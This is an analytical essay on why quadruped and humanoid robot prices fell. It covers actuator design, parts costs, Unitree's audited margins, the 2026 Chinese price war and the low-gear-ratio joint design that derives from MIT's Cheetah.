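# Manufacturing scale versus new materials as the cause of falling robot prices

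## What is a robot made of, and what can make it cheaper?

Legged robots walk on jointed limbs instead of rolling on wheels. The two main kinds are the quadruped, which has four legs and is known to most people as a robot dog, and the humanoid, which has a human-like body, usually with two legs and two arms. Both have become much cheaper within a few years. According to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), a capable quadruped once cost university laboratories $70,000 or more. Unitree, the Chinese company that leads the market, now sells its small Go2 quadruped from about $1,600.

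Robot prices have fallen as makers have built far more robots, designed them better, and perhaps accepted thinner margins. New materials might also have contributed, or the next large fall might depend on them. The main cause matters for predicting robotic coercion, meaning a state's or ruler's use of robots to enforce orders on its own population with few or no human enforcers. If robots cheap enough for that depend mainly on factories and software, people can estimate from current trends when they will arrive, but nobody can do so if they depend on a materials discovery.

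### Inside a quadruped

The Go2 weighs 15 kg and stands 40 cm high, according to iFixit's *Unitree Go2*. The engineering firm Simplexity took one apart for its *UniTree Go2 Quadruped Robot Dog Teardown*. Each of the four legs has three joints: one swings the leg out sideways, one swings it forward and back, and one bends the knee. An actuator drives each joint. It consists of a motor with its gearing, sensors and drive electronics, and it is the part that matters most for cost. The robot has twelve actuators, all with the same motor.

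Simplexity's *Unitree Go2 Motor Teardown* takes apart one of the robot's twelve motors, a squat cylinder 96 mm across and 40 mm deep. Inside, a ring of 42 permanent magnets turns around 36 fixed coils of wire. A circuit board feeds current to the coils in a changing pattern, which produces a rotating magnetic field that pulls the magnets around. Six power transistors switch the current, and a controller chip times the switching. The correct timing depends on the motor's exact position, so the board also carries an encoder, a sensor that reads the angle of a small magnet on the shaft.

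A motor like this spins too fast for a leg and with too little turning force (torque). The reducer, the gearing in the joint, lowers the speed and raises the torque. In the Go2's planetary reducer, a central gear with 9 teeth turns three gears around it, which roll along the inside of a fixed ring with 47 teeth and carry the output shaft with them. The gear ratio is 1 + 47/9, so the motor turns about 6.2 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets roughly 6.2 times the motor's torque, minus friction.

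Robot joints often use gear ratios of 100 to 1 or more so that a small motor can move a heavy load, but high-ratio gearing is hard to make. These joints usually use a strain-wave reducer, which works by flexing a thin toothed metal cup. Knuhtsen and colleagues count about 13 steps in its manufacture, including hours of heat treatment. Low-ratio planetary gears are easier to make, and many suppliers can cut them on ordinary equipment. However, a lower ratio requires more torque from the motor, so the motor must be bigger and runs hotter.

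The rest of the Go2 is less exotic. Its chassis is ribbed plastic, and a removable pack of cylindrical lithium-ion cells runs it for one to two hours. A heat sink with two fans cools the processor. A LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, spins in an aluminium cage on the head. Simplexity judged that the LiDAR is probably the most expensive single part and that the motors together are probably the largest cost. This fits the estimate in *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) that actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of a typical quadruped's bill of materials, the list of parts in one robot with the cost of each. Sensors can make up as much as 20 percent.

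### Inside a humanoid

A humanoid has the same kinds of parts, but more of them. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2025) gives a complete priced parts list for a humanoid 0.8 m tall that anyone can build from $4,312 of parts bought in the United States. Its 22 actuators cost $3,512, or 81 percent of the total. The computer costs $129, the two grippers $72 and the battery $70. The larger of its two actuator types costs $188, including $129 for a motor made for drones, $23 for bearings, $19 for the drive electronics, $3 for the encoder and $4 for printed plastic parts such as the gears. The same robot costs $3,236 with parts bought in China.

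This is a research machine that runs for about half an hour on a charge. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy P3 and the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, describes humanoids meant for factories. These can have 40 or more motor-driven joints, and they have aluminium or steel frames and batteries that last two to four hours. The best have five-fingered hands with touch sensors and about 24 separate movements per hand.

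McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) attributes 40 to 60 percent of a typical humanoid's bill of materials to actuators, 10 to 20 percent to sensing, 10 to 15 percent to computing and control, 5 to 10 percent to structure, 5 to 10 percent to the battery, and the remainder to wiring, cooling and similar items. These shares limit the savings from improving any one part. Even a free battery would cut the parts bill by at most a tenth, unless a better battery also let designers shrink other parts.

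Other estimates look quite different. The consultancy Roland Berger, in Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), puts actuators at only about a third.

| Estimate | Parts bill per robot | Actuators | Hands | Prices assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, typical humanoid | $30,000–150,000 | 40–60% | mostly inside actuators and sensing | current |
| Roland Berger, advanced | $11,000 | 36% | 13% | 2035, mass production |
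| Roland Berger, entry-level | $3,900 | 32% | 9% | 2035, mass production |
| Chi and colleagues, small research robot | $4,312 | 81% | 2% (simple grippers) | 2025, retail |

Part of the gap arises because Roland Berger counts encoders, drives, torque sensors and bearings separately from actuators, so its actuator figure covers less than a whole joint. Another part comes from the date its figures describe. The accompanying market totals imply about 30 million robots a year, which is the firm's optimistic case for 2035. It expects critical subsystems such as actuators to need cost cuts of 50 to 90 percent before robots sell widely. Batteries and chips are already mass-produced, so their prices have less room to fall. If actuators get cheaper faster than other parts, they will make up a smaller share of a robot's cost.

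Hands account for much of the difference between cheap and advanced models. A cheap humanoid has simple grippers or no hands. In the cost model of Bezold and colleagues, hands are the largest single item, and the most sophisticated cost more than $70,000. High-quality actuators from leading manufacturers cost up to ten times as much as basic ones, while the battery is always a small item. The model uses the prices a European buyer pays for small quantities of finished components, so the cost of the hands includes their maker's profit. It excludes assembly and software.

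Each part's share of the cost also depends on where the designer chooses to economise. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes a $6,000 miniature humanoid for which computers and motors together took 90 percent of the parts budget, because the robot had to carry a computer able to run its control software. The Berkeley robot uses a cheap mini PC, so actuators account for nearly all of its cost. No single breakdown fits every robot, but actuators are the largest item, or close to it, in every estimate.

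### Price, cost and margin

Robot prices can fall without robots becoming cheaper to make. The selling price is what the customer pays. Unit cost is what the maker spends on parts, labour and factory overhead to produce one robot. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after unit cost.

Suppose a firm sells a small robot for $2,000 that costs $1,000 to make, and a large one for $20,000 that costs $10,000. The gross margin is 50 percent on both. In its first year it sells 100 of each, at an average price of $11,000. In its second year it sells 900 small ones and 100 large ones, and the average price drops to $3,800. Average unit cost falls by the same proportion, from $5,500 to $1,900. Each robot's price and cost are unchanged, and the averages fell only because of the product mix, the share of sales that each model makes up. If the firm then cuts the small robot's price to $1,500,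 customers do pay less, but the robot still costs $1,000 to make. The whole cut comes out of its gross margin, which falls to 33 percent.

Real margins can be wide. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the parts in Unitree's G1 humanoid cost $8,976, against a price of $27,300 before tax. They calculate a 67 percent gross margin, although labour and overhead would lower it somewhat. The parts cost is also far below McKinsey's range for a typical humanoid. The audited accounts that Unitree published when it applied to list its shares are more reliable than outside estimates like this one, which rely on conversations with suppliers.

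### Five ways to a cheaper robot

Larger output lowers unit cost because some expenses, such as moulds and test rigs, do not grow with the number of robots. Suppliers also offer lower prices on large orders, and they invest in dedicated production lines once they expect the orders to continue. According to McKinsey, many makers of humanoid parts are just short of that point because demand is too small to justify the lines, and without the lines the parts stay too expensive for demand to grow.

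Better design can save money even on the first robot built. Luis Elenes, a mechanical engineer at Simplexity, told Understanding AI that using the same motor throughout the Go2 reduces the robot's cost and the number of different parts. The low-ratio reducer is another design choice that saves money.

Robots also benefit from parts developed for other industries. An existing component is a part that factories already make in volume for other products, or one that engineers have adapted from such a part without new materials science. The drone motors in the Berkeley robot are an example. McKinsey finds that motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics overlap heavily with the supply chain for electric cars, and that batteries and computing hardware benefit from the car and consumer electronics industries. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a quadruped battery that weighed about 12 kg in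 2010 now weighs about 6 kg, and that LiDAR prices have fallen by orders of magnitude. A robot maker benefits from such improvements even if it builds only ten robots a year. But the car and phone industries do little for the six-axis sensors that measure push and twist at a robot's joints, and few firms make the precision roller screws that some humanoids use in their limbs.

A robot maker can cut its price without reducing unit cost by accepting a lower margin. It can do this immediately, under pressure from a competitor or to win customers, but once the margin is gone, further price cuts require a lower unit cost.

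Here, a new material is a substance or battery chemistry not yet in mass production. The example closest to robotics is the solid-state battery, which replaces the liquid inside a lithium-ion cell with a solid. Bezold and colleagues say these batteries could store more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 200 for the cells in today's humanoids, but production cost is among the remaining obstacles. Such a battery would let a robot work longer, but it is less clear that it would make the robot cheaper, because batteries are now a small part of a robot's cost.

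A good deal of the engineering that makes robots cheaper depends on neither manufacturing scale nor new materials. One example is replacing machined metal with plastic. *Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) presents a humanoid 1.11 m tall that costs about $6,800 to build. Robots of that size usually need structural parts that a computer-controlled machine carves out of solid metal, which is slow and expensive in small numbers. The University of Michigan team instead cuts flat aluminium plates with a water jet, pauses a desktop 3D printer halfway through a part, lays the plate in the cavity and resumes printing to seal it in. In a computer simulation of the shin, the plate made the part 8.3 times as stiff as plastic alone and nearly halved the peak stress in the plastic. The knee and ankle gears are also printed, in nylon reinforced with carbon fibre.

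The saving on that shin comes from a better way of shaping known materials, not from a new material. Scale does not explain it either, since a laboratory that builds a single Arcadian gets the benefit. The size of the saving is hard to estimate. Shen and colleagues list another robot of about the same height, the Duke Humanoid, at $16,000 with machined parts, but the two designs differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. Printed plastic is also weaker than metal, so the Arcadian gears are a standard size that lets users swap in metal ones for heavier loads. The Berkeley team also worried about the strength of its plastic gears, and chose a gear shape that spreads the load over many teeth.

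Substituting a known material does not always save money. Roland Berger suggests making robot frames lighter with PEEK, a strong, heat-resistant plastic already used in the aerospace and medical industries, but it costs five to ten times as much as normal industrial plastics. A saving would come from scale if factories made more PEEK and its price fell, or from design if a designer found a way to use less of it. Neither requires anyone to invent a material. This distinction matters for predicting when robot prices will fall, because a company can schedule a redesign or a new production line but not a discovery.

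## How far have prices fallen, and how far have costs?

### From Spot to the R1

Boston Dynamics began general sales of its Spot quadruped in June 2020 at $74,500. Spot weighs about 32 kg, carries up to 14 kg of instruments and mostly inspects industrial sites. That year Unitree offered a smaller quadruped, the A1, for less than $10,000. Its successor, the Go1, started at $2,700 in 2021, and the Go2 followed in 2023 at about $1,600.

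Speed did not fall with price. The A1 could run at 3.3 metres per second and the Go1 at 4.7, according to Unitree's share prospectus of May 2026, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*. But the Go2 weighs less than half as much as Spot and carries less, and Unitree makes a separate B series for industrial inspection and rescue. Comparing the Go2's price with Spot's therefore exaggerates how much cheaper it has become to do the same job.

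A starting price also covers only the most basic version. *“白菜价”的人形机器人，没法进厂“打螺丝”* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives prices from a Unitree shop that two reporters visited in June 2026. The Go2 Air cost 8,697 yuan (about $1,300) after a discount, and the Go2 Pro cost 15,100 yuan. The Go2-W, which has wheels on its feet and can run software written by its owner, cost 59,999 yuan.

Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, appeared in August 2023. It is about 1.8 m tall, and Unitree sold five that year for an average of 593,400 yuan each, roughly $84,000. The G1, about 1.3 m tall and 35 kg, followed in May 2024, starting at 99,000 yuan. The R1, about 1.2 m tall and 25 kg, came out in July 2025, starting at 39,900 yuan. In June 2026 Unitree cut the R1's starting price to 29,900 yuan and began offering immediate delivery, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). A simpler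 version, the R1 Air, already cost 29,900 yuan earlier that month. Unitree had also launched a two-armed R1 starting at 26,900 yuan, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026).

The price of a Unitree humanoid fell by about 95 percent from the first H1s to the R1. However, the R1 is two-thirds as tall as the H1 and weighs about half as much, so it needs smaller motors, a smaller battery and less metal. The only price cut to a single model in this sequence was 25 percent, on the R1.

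All three humanoids are agile, but their capacity for useful work is limited. The H1 performed a standing backflip in early 2024 and the G1 a sideways flip a year later. The R1 can respond to speech and camera images. However, the basic G1 and R1 have no working fingers, and the technical head of a Shanghai robot company told Wang and Zhang that humanoids costing a few tens of thousands of yuan mostly perform simple programmed movements. He put the price of a two-legged robot suitable for serious software development at 400,000 to 500,000 yuan or more. That looks high compared with the price of the G1, which many laboratories use, but cheap models leave out expensive parts. The head of the research firm GGII explained that robots for shows and reception desks can do without the force and touch sensors that factory work requires.

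### Quadrupeds: most of the saving reached the customer

Unitree reports in its accounts how many quadrupeds and humanoids it sold, the revenue from each type and the cost of making them. Dividing revenue and cost by the number sold gives an average price and an average unit cost. The amounts below are in yuan and exclude value-added tax, which shop prices include.

| Robots and period | Units sold | Average price | Unit cost | Gross profit per robot | Gross margin |
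|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds, 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 | 22,300 | 16,400 | 42% |
| Quadrupeds, 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 | 16,700 | 44% |
| Quadrupeds, 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,700 | 16,600 | 52% |
| Quadrupeds, Jan–Sep 2025 | 17,946 | 27,200 | 12,100 | 15,100 | 55% |
| Quadrupeds, full-year 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 13,100 | 17,200 | 57% |
| Humanoids, 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 520,200 | 88% |
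| Humanoids, 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 82,300 | 178,400 | 68% |
| Humanoids, Jan–Sep 2025 | 3,551 | 167,600 | 62,200 | 105,400 | 63% |
| Humanoids, full-year 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 105,100 | 63% |

Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, the average price of Unitree's quadrupeds fell by about 11,400 yuan, or 30 percent, while unit cost fell by about 10,200 yuan, or 46 percent. Lower cost therefore offset about 89 percent of the price fall, and the remaining 11 percent reduced Unitree's gross profit on each robot.

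Gross margin rose over the same period even though Unitree earned slightly less per robot, because a similar profit in yuan is a larger share of a lower price. Gross profit per quadruped stayed between 15,100 and 17,200 yuan in every period while unit cost nearly halved, so Unitree passed almost the whole saving on to customers.

The full-year figures for 2025 change the split. The average price is higher, at 30,300 yuan, which reduces the fall since 2022 to 8,300 yuan. Unit cost is also higher, but still 9,200 yuan below its 2022 level. On these figures, cost fell by 900 yuan more than price, so cheaper production accounts for all of the price fall.

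The difference comes from the last quarter of 2025. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the annual ones shows that Unitree sold about 5,100 quadrupeds in that quarter at an average of 41,200 yuan, about 50% more than the average for the first nine months. This is probably because it sold a larger proportion of expensive models, since universities and companies often buy towards the end of their budget year. A general price rise of that size is hard to believe in a falling market. Unit cost also rose in the quarter, to about 16,600 yuan, which is consistent with selling bigger robots.

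Product mix can change the average price and unit cost substantially within a single year. Unitree does not publish sales by model, so nobody can tell from its accounts how much cheaper a particular Go2 became to build. Unitree attributes the lower unit cost to better production methods and cheaper purchasing at higher volume, and the lower average price partly to product mix. Still, cheaper production accounts for most or all of the fall in quadruped prices, whichever end date one chooses.

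### Humanoids: the margin was enormous to begin with

Humanoid prices fell much further, and lower costs explain much less of the drop. Between 2023 and the first nine months of 2025, the average price fell by 425,800 yuan, or 72 percent, while unit cost fell by only 11,000 yuan, or 15 percent. The lower unit cost accounts for less than 3 percent of the price drop.

The starting point of that comparison is weak because it is only five robots, sold at an 88 percent gross margin when working humanoids were rare. Unitree says later years are not comparable. The five robots' unit cost is also questionable, because the average rose to 82,300 yuan in 2024 even though the G1, launched that year, costs less to make than the H1. The first five H1s may have been simpler than later ones, or the cost of such a small batch may not be informative.

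2024 is a fairer starting point. From then to the first nine months of 2025, the average price fell by 93,100 yuan and unit cost fell by 20,100 yuan, so lower costs account for about 22 percent of the price drop. The share is 20 percent using figures for the full year 2025 and the slightly revised 2024 figures in the May prospectus.

Scarcity accounted for part of the rest. The rental market shows why customers would pay several times what a humanoid cost to build. A rental platform told Wang and Zhang that in early 2025, just after humanoids became a national sensation, a robot costing 100,000 yuan could earn 25,000 yuan a day, enough to recover the purchase price in four days. A buyer in that position wants a robot quickly and has little reason to haggle over the maker's margin. Manufacturers lose this advantage once several of them can deliver from stock.

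The G1 also lowered the average price. Unitree says the G1 has a lower price, unit cost and gross margin than the H1, and it quickly became the main seller. This shift also lowered average unit cost, so even the 20 or 22 percent above includes some saving from building a smaller robot and overstates how much cheaper a given model became to make.

Finally, Unitree chose to cut its prices in 2025. It calls the cuts moderate and says they were meant to strengthen its position in the industry. The accounts do not include sales by model, so it is not possible to tell how much of the fall came from these cuts and how much from the G1.

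Unitree was still selling humanoids in 2025 for about 2.7 times what they cost to make. The audited average cost across all its humanoids that year was around $9,000 per robot, including labour and overhead, with a margin of 63 percent. Knuhtsen and colleagues were close with their estimate for the G1 of $8,976 in parts and a 67 percent gross margin.

The percentages above compare the fall in production cost, in yuan, with the fall in price. But a firm may set prices as a multiple of cost, in which case lower costs account for more of the fall. If Unitree had kept its 2024 gross margin of 68 percent, the lower production costs of 2025 would have reduced the average price to about 197,000 yuan. That reduction is 68 percent of the actual fall, compared with 22 percent under the first method. For the period since 2023, the second method raises the share from under 3 percent to about 21 percent.

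Counting yuan is the better method here because it separates money saved in production from profit that Unitree gave up. If a firm saves one yuan in production and cuts its price by three, the other two come out of profit. The alternative method is still useful, because falling costs may have triggered price cuts larger than the savings. Under both methods, humanoid prices fell faster than costs.

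A cheaper material lowers a robot's price by lowering its unit cost, so new materials cannot explain more of the fall in humanoid prices than the fall in unit cost does. Between 2024 and 2025, unit cost fell by about 20,000 yuan per robot, partly because the robot was smaller. Forecasters should also be careful with the 72 percent figure, because it reflects the end of an unusually high margin, which can happen only once. Production costs fell by about 15 percent over the same period.

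### The price war of 2026

By the spring of 2026 several Chinese firms were competing to sell the cheapest humanoid. Noetix, a Beijing start-up, had priced its 94 cm, 12 kg Bumi at 9,998 yuan in October 2025. *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (Fu, 2026) reports that the first 500 sold out in two days. Booster Robotics offered its K1 from 29,900 yuan, the same as the R1's reduced price. Larger machines became cheaper too. China Daily reports that Astribot's T1, an industrial humanoid, starts at 89,900 yuan, and that the average price of Leju's Kuavo humanoids fell 26 percent in 2025, to 308,100 yuan.

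Second-hand prices fell further. Fu found older development robots that had cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan selling for 30,000 to 60,000 yuan in May 2026. They included early H1s, so a used H1 sold for less than the 73,200 yuan Unitree spent building each of the first five. Cai (2026), in *想買個機器人嗎？*, relays a Chinese newspaper's account of owners selling off batches of prototypes at "50,000 yuan a cartload". Even nearly new R1 Airs sold for 18,000 to 23,000 yuan, compared with a retail price of 29,900.

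Clearance prices like these are weak evidence of production costs. The seller has already spent the money and will take whatever an outdated machine can fetch, which is not much when a new, better-supported one costs 29,900 yuan. But these prices matter to manufacturers, because used robots compete with new ones.

Rental rates also fell sharply, though reported levels vary. Fu reports a fall from as much as 10,000 yuan a day in 2025 to between 800 and 1,500. A Beijing rental firm interviewed for China News Jingwei's *机器人没有一部手机贵了* (2026) still charged about 4,000 yuan, down from a peak of 20,000 in February 2025. At 1,000 yuan a day, a 100,000-yuan robot needs a hundred days of bookings to pay for itself instead of four, so rental income no longer justifies paying a scarcity price.

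Lower prices attracted new buyers. A Unitree reseller told China News Jingwei that he had sold 23 R1s in two months at 60,000 yuan each, while a developer version of the G1, priced at 148,000 yuan, had sold 50 in a year. His R1 price was twice the advertised starting price, another sign that many customers do not buy the basic version.

Sources disagree about how much of the fall in prices reflects lower costs. An anonymous industry insider quoted in Phoenix Weekly's *机器人“价格战”，快要打不动了* (2026) attributed 40 to 50 percent of the low price of a 10,000-yuan robot to cheaper Chinese parts, and 50 to 60 percent to manufacturers deliberately underpricing to win users and data. The insider did not show how they calculated this. The head of GGII put the maturing supply chain first among the causes. The Shanghai executive whom Wang and Zhang interviewed thought output was still too small for parts to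 have become dramatically cheaper, and said that some firms cut prices to attract investors or open up a market.

It is hard to tell which of these views fits the R1. Phoenix Weekly reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the robot's parts cost less than 40,000 yuan and its gross margin is about 40 percent. Those numbers do not fit the 29,900-yuan version. Without value-added tax, that price is about 26,500 yuan, so a 40 percent margin would require a unit cost of about 15,900. If the parts cost close to 40,000 yuan, a 40 percent margin implies a price of at least 67,000 before tax. Perhaps Wang was describing a better-equipped R1. The figures are not enough to determine whether Unitree makes money on the cheapest version.

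Prices have fallen less in the rest of the market. The average price of an industrial robot fell about 13 percent in 2025, according to GGII. In 2026 the manufacturers Inovance and Efort raised their prices, and Phoenix Weekly puts the typical increase at 5 to 15 percent. These firms mainly sell robot arms to factories, which need precise machines that can run for years. They had no 88 percent margin from scarcity to cut, and metals and memory chips had become more expensive.

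### Can such prices last?

Unitree's falling profits may be a sign that the price war was already hurting the company. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 68 percent from a year earlier, but its profit excluding one-off items fell 53 percent, from 84.8 million to 40.3 million yuan. For the first half of the year, Unitree forecast that revenue would grow 36 to 45 percent and that the same profit measure would fall 6 to 22 percent.

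The company instead attributes the fall in profit to higher spending. Research spending rose by 38 million yuan in the quarter, nearly as much as profit fell, and the company also paid heavily for publicity around China's televised Spring Festival gala. It reported no major change in the selling prices of its main products between the end of 2025 and the prospectus in May. The weak quarter is therefore evidence of rising expenses more than of thinner margins on robots. It also came before the R1's price cut in June. The half-year forecast implies a second-quarter profit between 10 percent lower and 12 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025, so the business does not appear to be in distress.

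Unitree warns in its prospectus that cooling demand for rentals could spread to manufacturers and set off price competition, and that it may struggle to keep its high gross margin. It names Tesla, carmakers and consumer electronics firms as competitors with large resources.

Unitree can afford a price war for some time. Its gross profit in 2025 was 1,027 million yuan, including 548 million from humanoids. Selling, administrative, research and financial expenses were 338 million, excluding a 349 million yuan accounting charge for employee shares. If Unitree had sold every humanoid that year at unit cost, it would still have had about 141 million yuan left before tax, that share charge and some smaller items. This surplus will shrink if expenses keep growing as they did in early 2026. The company plans to use money from its share sale to invest 2.02 billion yuan over three years in AI models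 for its robots, compared with a total research expense of 145 million in 2025.

Most of its rivals have no such cushion. Unitree compares itself with four other Chinese robot makers:

| Company, 2025 | Gross margin | Selling, administration and research, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 60% | 20% (without the employee share charge) |
| Deep Robotics | 53% | 47% |
| Dobot | 46% | 72% |
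| Leju | 41% | 70% |
| UBTech | 38% | 66% |

Dobot, Leju and UBTech all spent more on running and developing the business than they earned in gross profit. They sell different mixes of products, and young companies often lose money while they grow. But if they have to match Unitree's price cuts, they will need investors to cover their losses. Some sellers with very low prices may therefore raise them or close when funding becomes scarce. Fu reports GGII's estimate that the average Chinese humanoid cost about 100,000 yuan to make in early 2026. This also suggests that the typical manufacturer has much higher production costs than Unitree, although the average includes larger robots.

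Prices are nevertheless unlikely to return to their 2023 level. That level depended on a shortage that has ended, and Unitree was earning a healthy margin on its humanoids at less than a third of it. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast quoted by Phoenix Weekly, expects the average price of a humanoid worldwide to keep falling, from $41,800 in 2025 to $21,300 in 2035.

Unitree can lower its prices only so far by cutting margins. If it gave up its entire gross profit on humanoids, the average price of its 2025 range would drop from 166,400 yuan to 61,300 yuan, the average cost of building one. According to Fu, Wang has spoken publicly of an eventual price of 3,000 to 4,000 yuan. That is about one-seventeenth of the 2025 building cost, so Unitree could not reach it by cutting margins alone.

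## What made Chinese robots cheaper to build?

Unitree's unit cost fell as it built more robots, but an earlier joint design accounted for part of the saving. By 2018, engineers had shown that a robot could run, jump and do a backflip without hydraulics, built-in springs or force sensors in its legs. The joints in today's cheap quadrupeds closely follow that design.

### A simpler leg joint

A legged robot's foot hits the ground at every step, sometimes harder than planned, and the shock travels up the leg into the gears. The joint must survive this shock and also control how hard the foot pushes. The robot balances by adjusting that force.

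Boston Dynamics used hydraulics in BigDog and several later robots. Katz's MIT master's thesis, *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (2018), explains why this worked well. Oil spreads an impact over the large surface of its channels, while gears concentrate it on a few small teeth. Hydraulics also make it easier to build strong ankles and wrists without adding much weight to them. But the oil loses energy as it flows and leaks inside the valves. A quadruped without powered ankles can carry all its motors near the body, so hydraulics help it less.

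Some designers added a spring to electric joints with high-ratio gearing to protect the gears. The spring also serves as a force sensor, since the amount it bends indicates the torque. But Katz notes that such joints often need expensive gearing with very little play, and many use three position sensors instead of one.

An MIT team removed the spring and the force sensor from its Cheetah, a running quadruped. *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah* (Wensing, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a wide, flat motor with a single-stage 5.8:1 planetary gearbox. The controller estimates the force at the foot from the motor's current. This works because torque depends on current in a known way, and low-ratio gears distort that relationship less than high-ratio ones.

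Low gearing also softens impacts. When a foot hits the ground, the collision slows the spinning part of the motor (the rotor) as well as the leg. The rotor's effective inertia at the joint is its own inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. Wensing and colleagues compared the Cheetah with a model of the humanoid Hubo, which they assumed had 160-to-1 gearing. Hubo's rotor had about one-ninetieth the inertia of the Cheetah's, but its effective inertia at the joint was about eight times as large (0.085 against 0.010 kg·m²).

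The team also calculated how well each robot's joints give way on impact, on a scale from 0 (locked joints) to 1 (joints that yield perfectly). On average, the Cheetah scored 90 percent as high as an imaginary version of itself with springs. Hubo scored 52 percent as high as its own spring version, partly because it carries heavy motors low in its legs.

The motor is wide because low gearing requires it to produce more torque. A motor's torque per kilogram rises roughly in proportion to the radius of the gap between its magnets and coils, so a wide, short motor produces more torque than a narrow, long one of the same weight. Widening the motor is practical only up to a point, since a Cheetah motor with no gears would have had to be 76 cm across.

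The cheaper sensing is less accurate. Wensing and colleagues had the Cheetah bound across a force sensor and compared the readings with the forces the controller commanded. The average errors were 14 to 23 percent vertically and 24 to 34 percent horizontally. The Cheetah could still run at 6 metres per second and jump obstacles up to 80 percent of its leg length.

### From custom motors to drone motors

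The MIT Cheetah was expensive even with electric drive, because the team designed its own motors and had every part made in small numbers. Katz built an actuator on the same principles with parts that cost about $300 in batches of fewer than 50. He puts this at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of the Cheetah's actuators, which implies about $3,000 to $30,000 for each of those. All the hardware in his twelve-jointed robot, later known as the Mini Cheetah, cost less than one actuator from its larger predecessor.

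The largest change was to use a large drone's motor, which cost $60 to $90. Katz had pointed out in an earlier thesis, *Low cost, high performance actuators for dynamic robots* (2016), that the market for drones and model aircraft had made powerful motors extremely cheap, and that roboticists had mostly ignored them. He also used gears from suppliers' catalogues and ordinary bearings that cost a few dollars each. The special bearing best suited to the output cost over $100 and would have raised the parts cost by more than half.

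Some of the savings came from small changes to the drawings. In the first batch of housings, the machine shop cut matching holes from opposite sides of the metal, and many did not line up. Katz moved the holes to the same side wherever he could, so the machine could cut them in one operation. After that, even very cheap machine shops could make usable parts.

Katz also had to check that ordinary gears would survive a collision without a spring. If a moving leg stops dead, the peak torque on the central gear is

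peak torque = n × J × ω × ωₙ

where n is the gear ratio, J the rotor's inertia, ω the speed of the joint and ωₙ the natural frequency at which the leg and foot flex. A stiffer leg has a higher natural frequency and passes on a sharper blow. The gear could take 11 N·m. At the joint's top speed, it would survive as long as the leg and foot flexed at no more than about 101 cycles per second. Katz expected the ordinary give in the leg and foot to keep the frequency below that.

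The catalogue gears leave 0.28 degrees of play at the joint, and the motor's torque is slightly uneven. That would be a serious fault in many factory robots, but Katz argued that a walking robot rarely needs to place its foot with better than centimetre accuracy. His robot did a backflip from a standing start, which he believed was a first for a quadruped.

Katz relied on the scale of the drone industry to cut costs. Mass production of robots cannot explain the saving, because he had built only 26 actuators. He also did not need a new material.

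Unitree's joints closely resemble Katz's. His actuator is 96 mm across and 40 mm deep, with 42 magnets and 6-to-1 planetary gearing. The Go2's motor has the same diameter, depth and number of magnets, and nearly the same gear ratio. This does not prove that Unitree copied MIT. According to Unitree's May prospectus, its technology goes back to XDog, a quadruped that its founder Wang Xingxing developed as a master's student, also with cheap brushless motors whose magnets spin around the coils. Unitree dates from 2016, two years before Katz's second thesis. Katz and Wang may have arrived at similar joints because both started from the motors that hobbyists were buying.

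The design also has limits. Wensing and colleagues note that a robot that walks slowly with heavy loads could save energy with higher gearing. A humanoid that lifts boxes all day may therefore need more expensive reducers than one that dances.

### What Unitree buys

Unitree (2026), in the March draft of its prospectus, divides its purchases into broad categories. The May version adds the full year 2025.

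| Share of purchases | 2022 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Full-year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical parts: machined, die-cast and plastic parts, fasteners | 40% | 48% | 51% |
| Electronics: chips, circuit boards, transistors | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| Electrical parts: batteries, wires, lights | 17% | 22% | 22% |
| Packaging and sundries | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Basic materials: steel, aluminium, copper, non-metals | 0.2% | 1% | 0.8% |
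| Total (million yuan) | 75 | 520 | 794 |

Basic materials were only 1 percent of Unitree's purchases in the first nine months of 2025, or about 5 million yuan, but this understates how much materials affect the cost of a robot because it excludes the materials in purchased parts. The price of a machined aluminium part includes the aluminium, and the price of a battery includes the lithium and other materials in its cells. In 2022 Unitree paid 2.4 million yuan to a Dongguan company with "magnetic materials" in its name, presumably for motor magnets, and recorded it under mechanical parts. This was about 15 times what Unitree spent on all its basic materials that year.

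The table therefore gives little indication of how much of the cost is material and how much is shaping and assembly, but it does show that Unitree buys almost everything as finished or half-finished parts. If a new material made robots cheaper, Unitree would probably get cheaper or better-performing parts from its suppliers.

The share spent on electronics fell from 40 to 22 percent. Unitree says this is because it stockpiled components in 2022, when the market was unsettled, and because later versions of its robots needed fewer of them. The company designs its own power and computing boards and leaves out connectors and circuits that the robot does not use. Since part of the 2022 figure was stockpiling, the redesign accounts for only part of the fall.

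### Cheaper parts or less labour?

Unitree also divides its production costs into direct materials (everything that goes into the product, including motor parts, chips and batteries), labour and factory overhead. In 2022, direct materials made up 74 percent of costs, labour 10 percent and overhead 16 percent. The split hardly changed until 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, direct materials rose to 80 percent, while labour fell to 8 percent and overhead to 12 percent.

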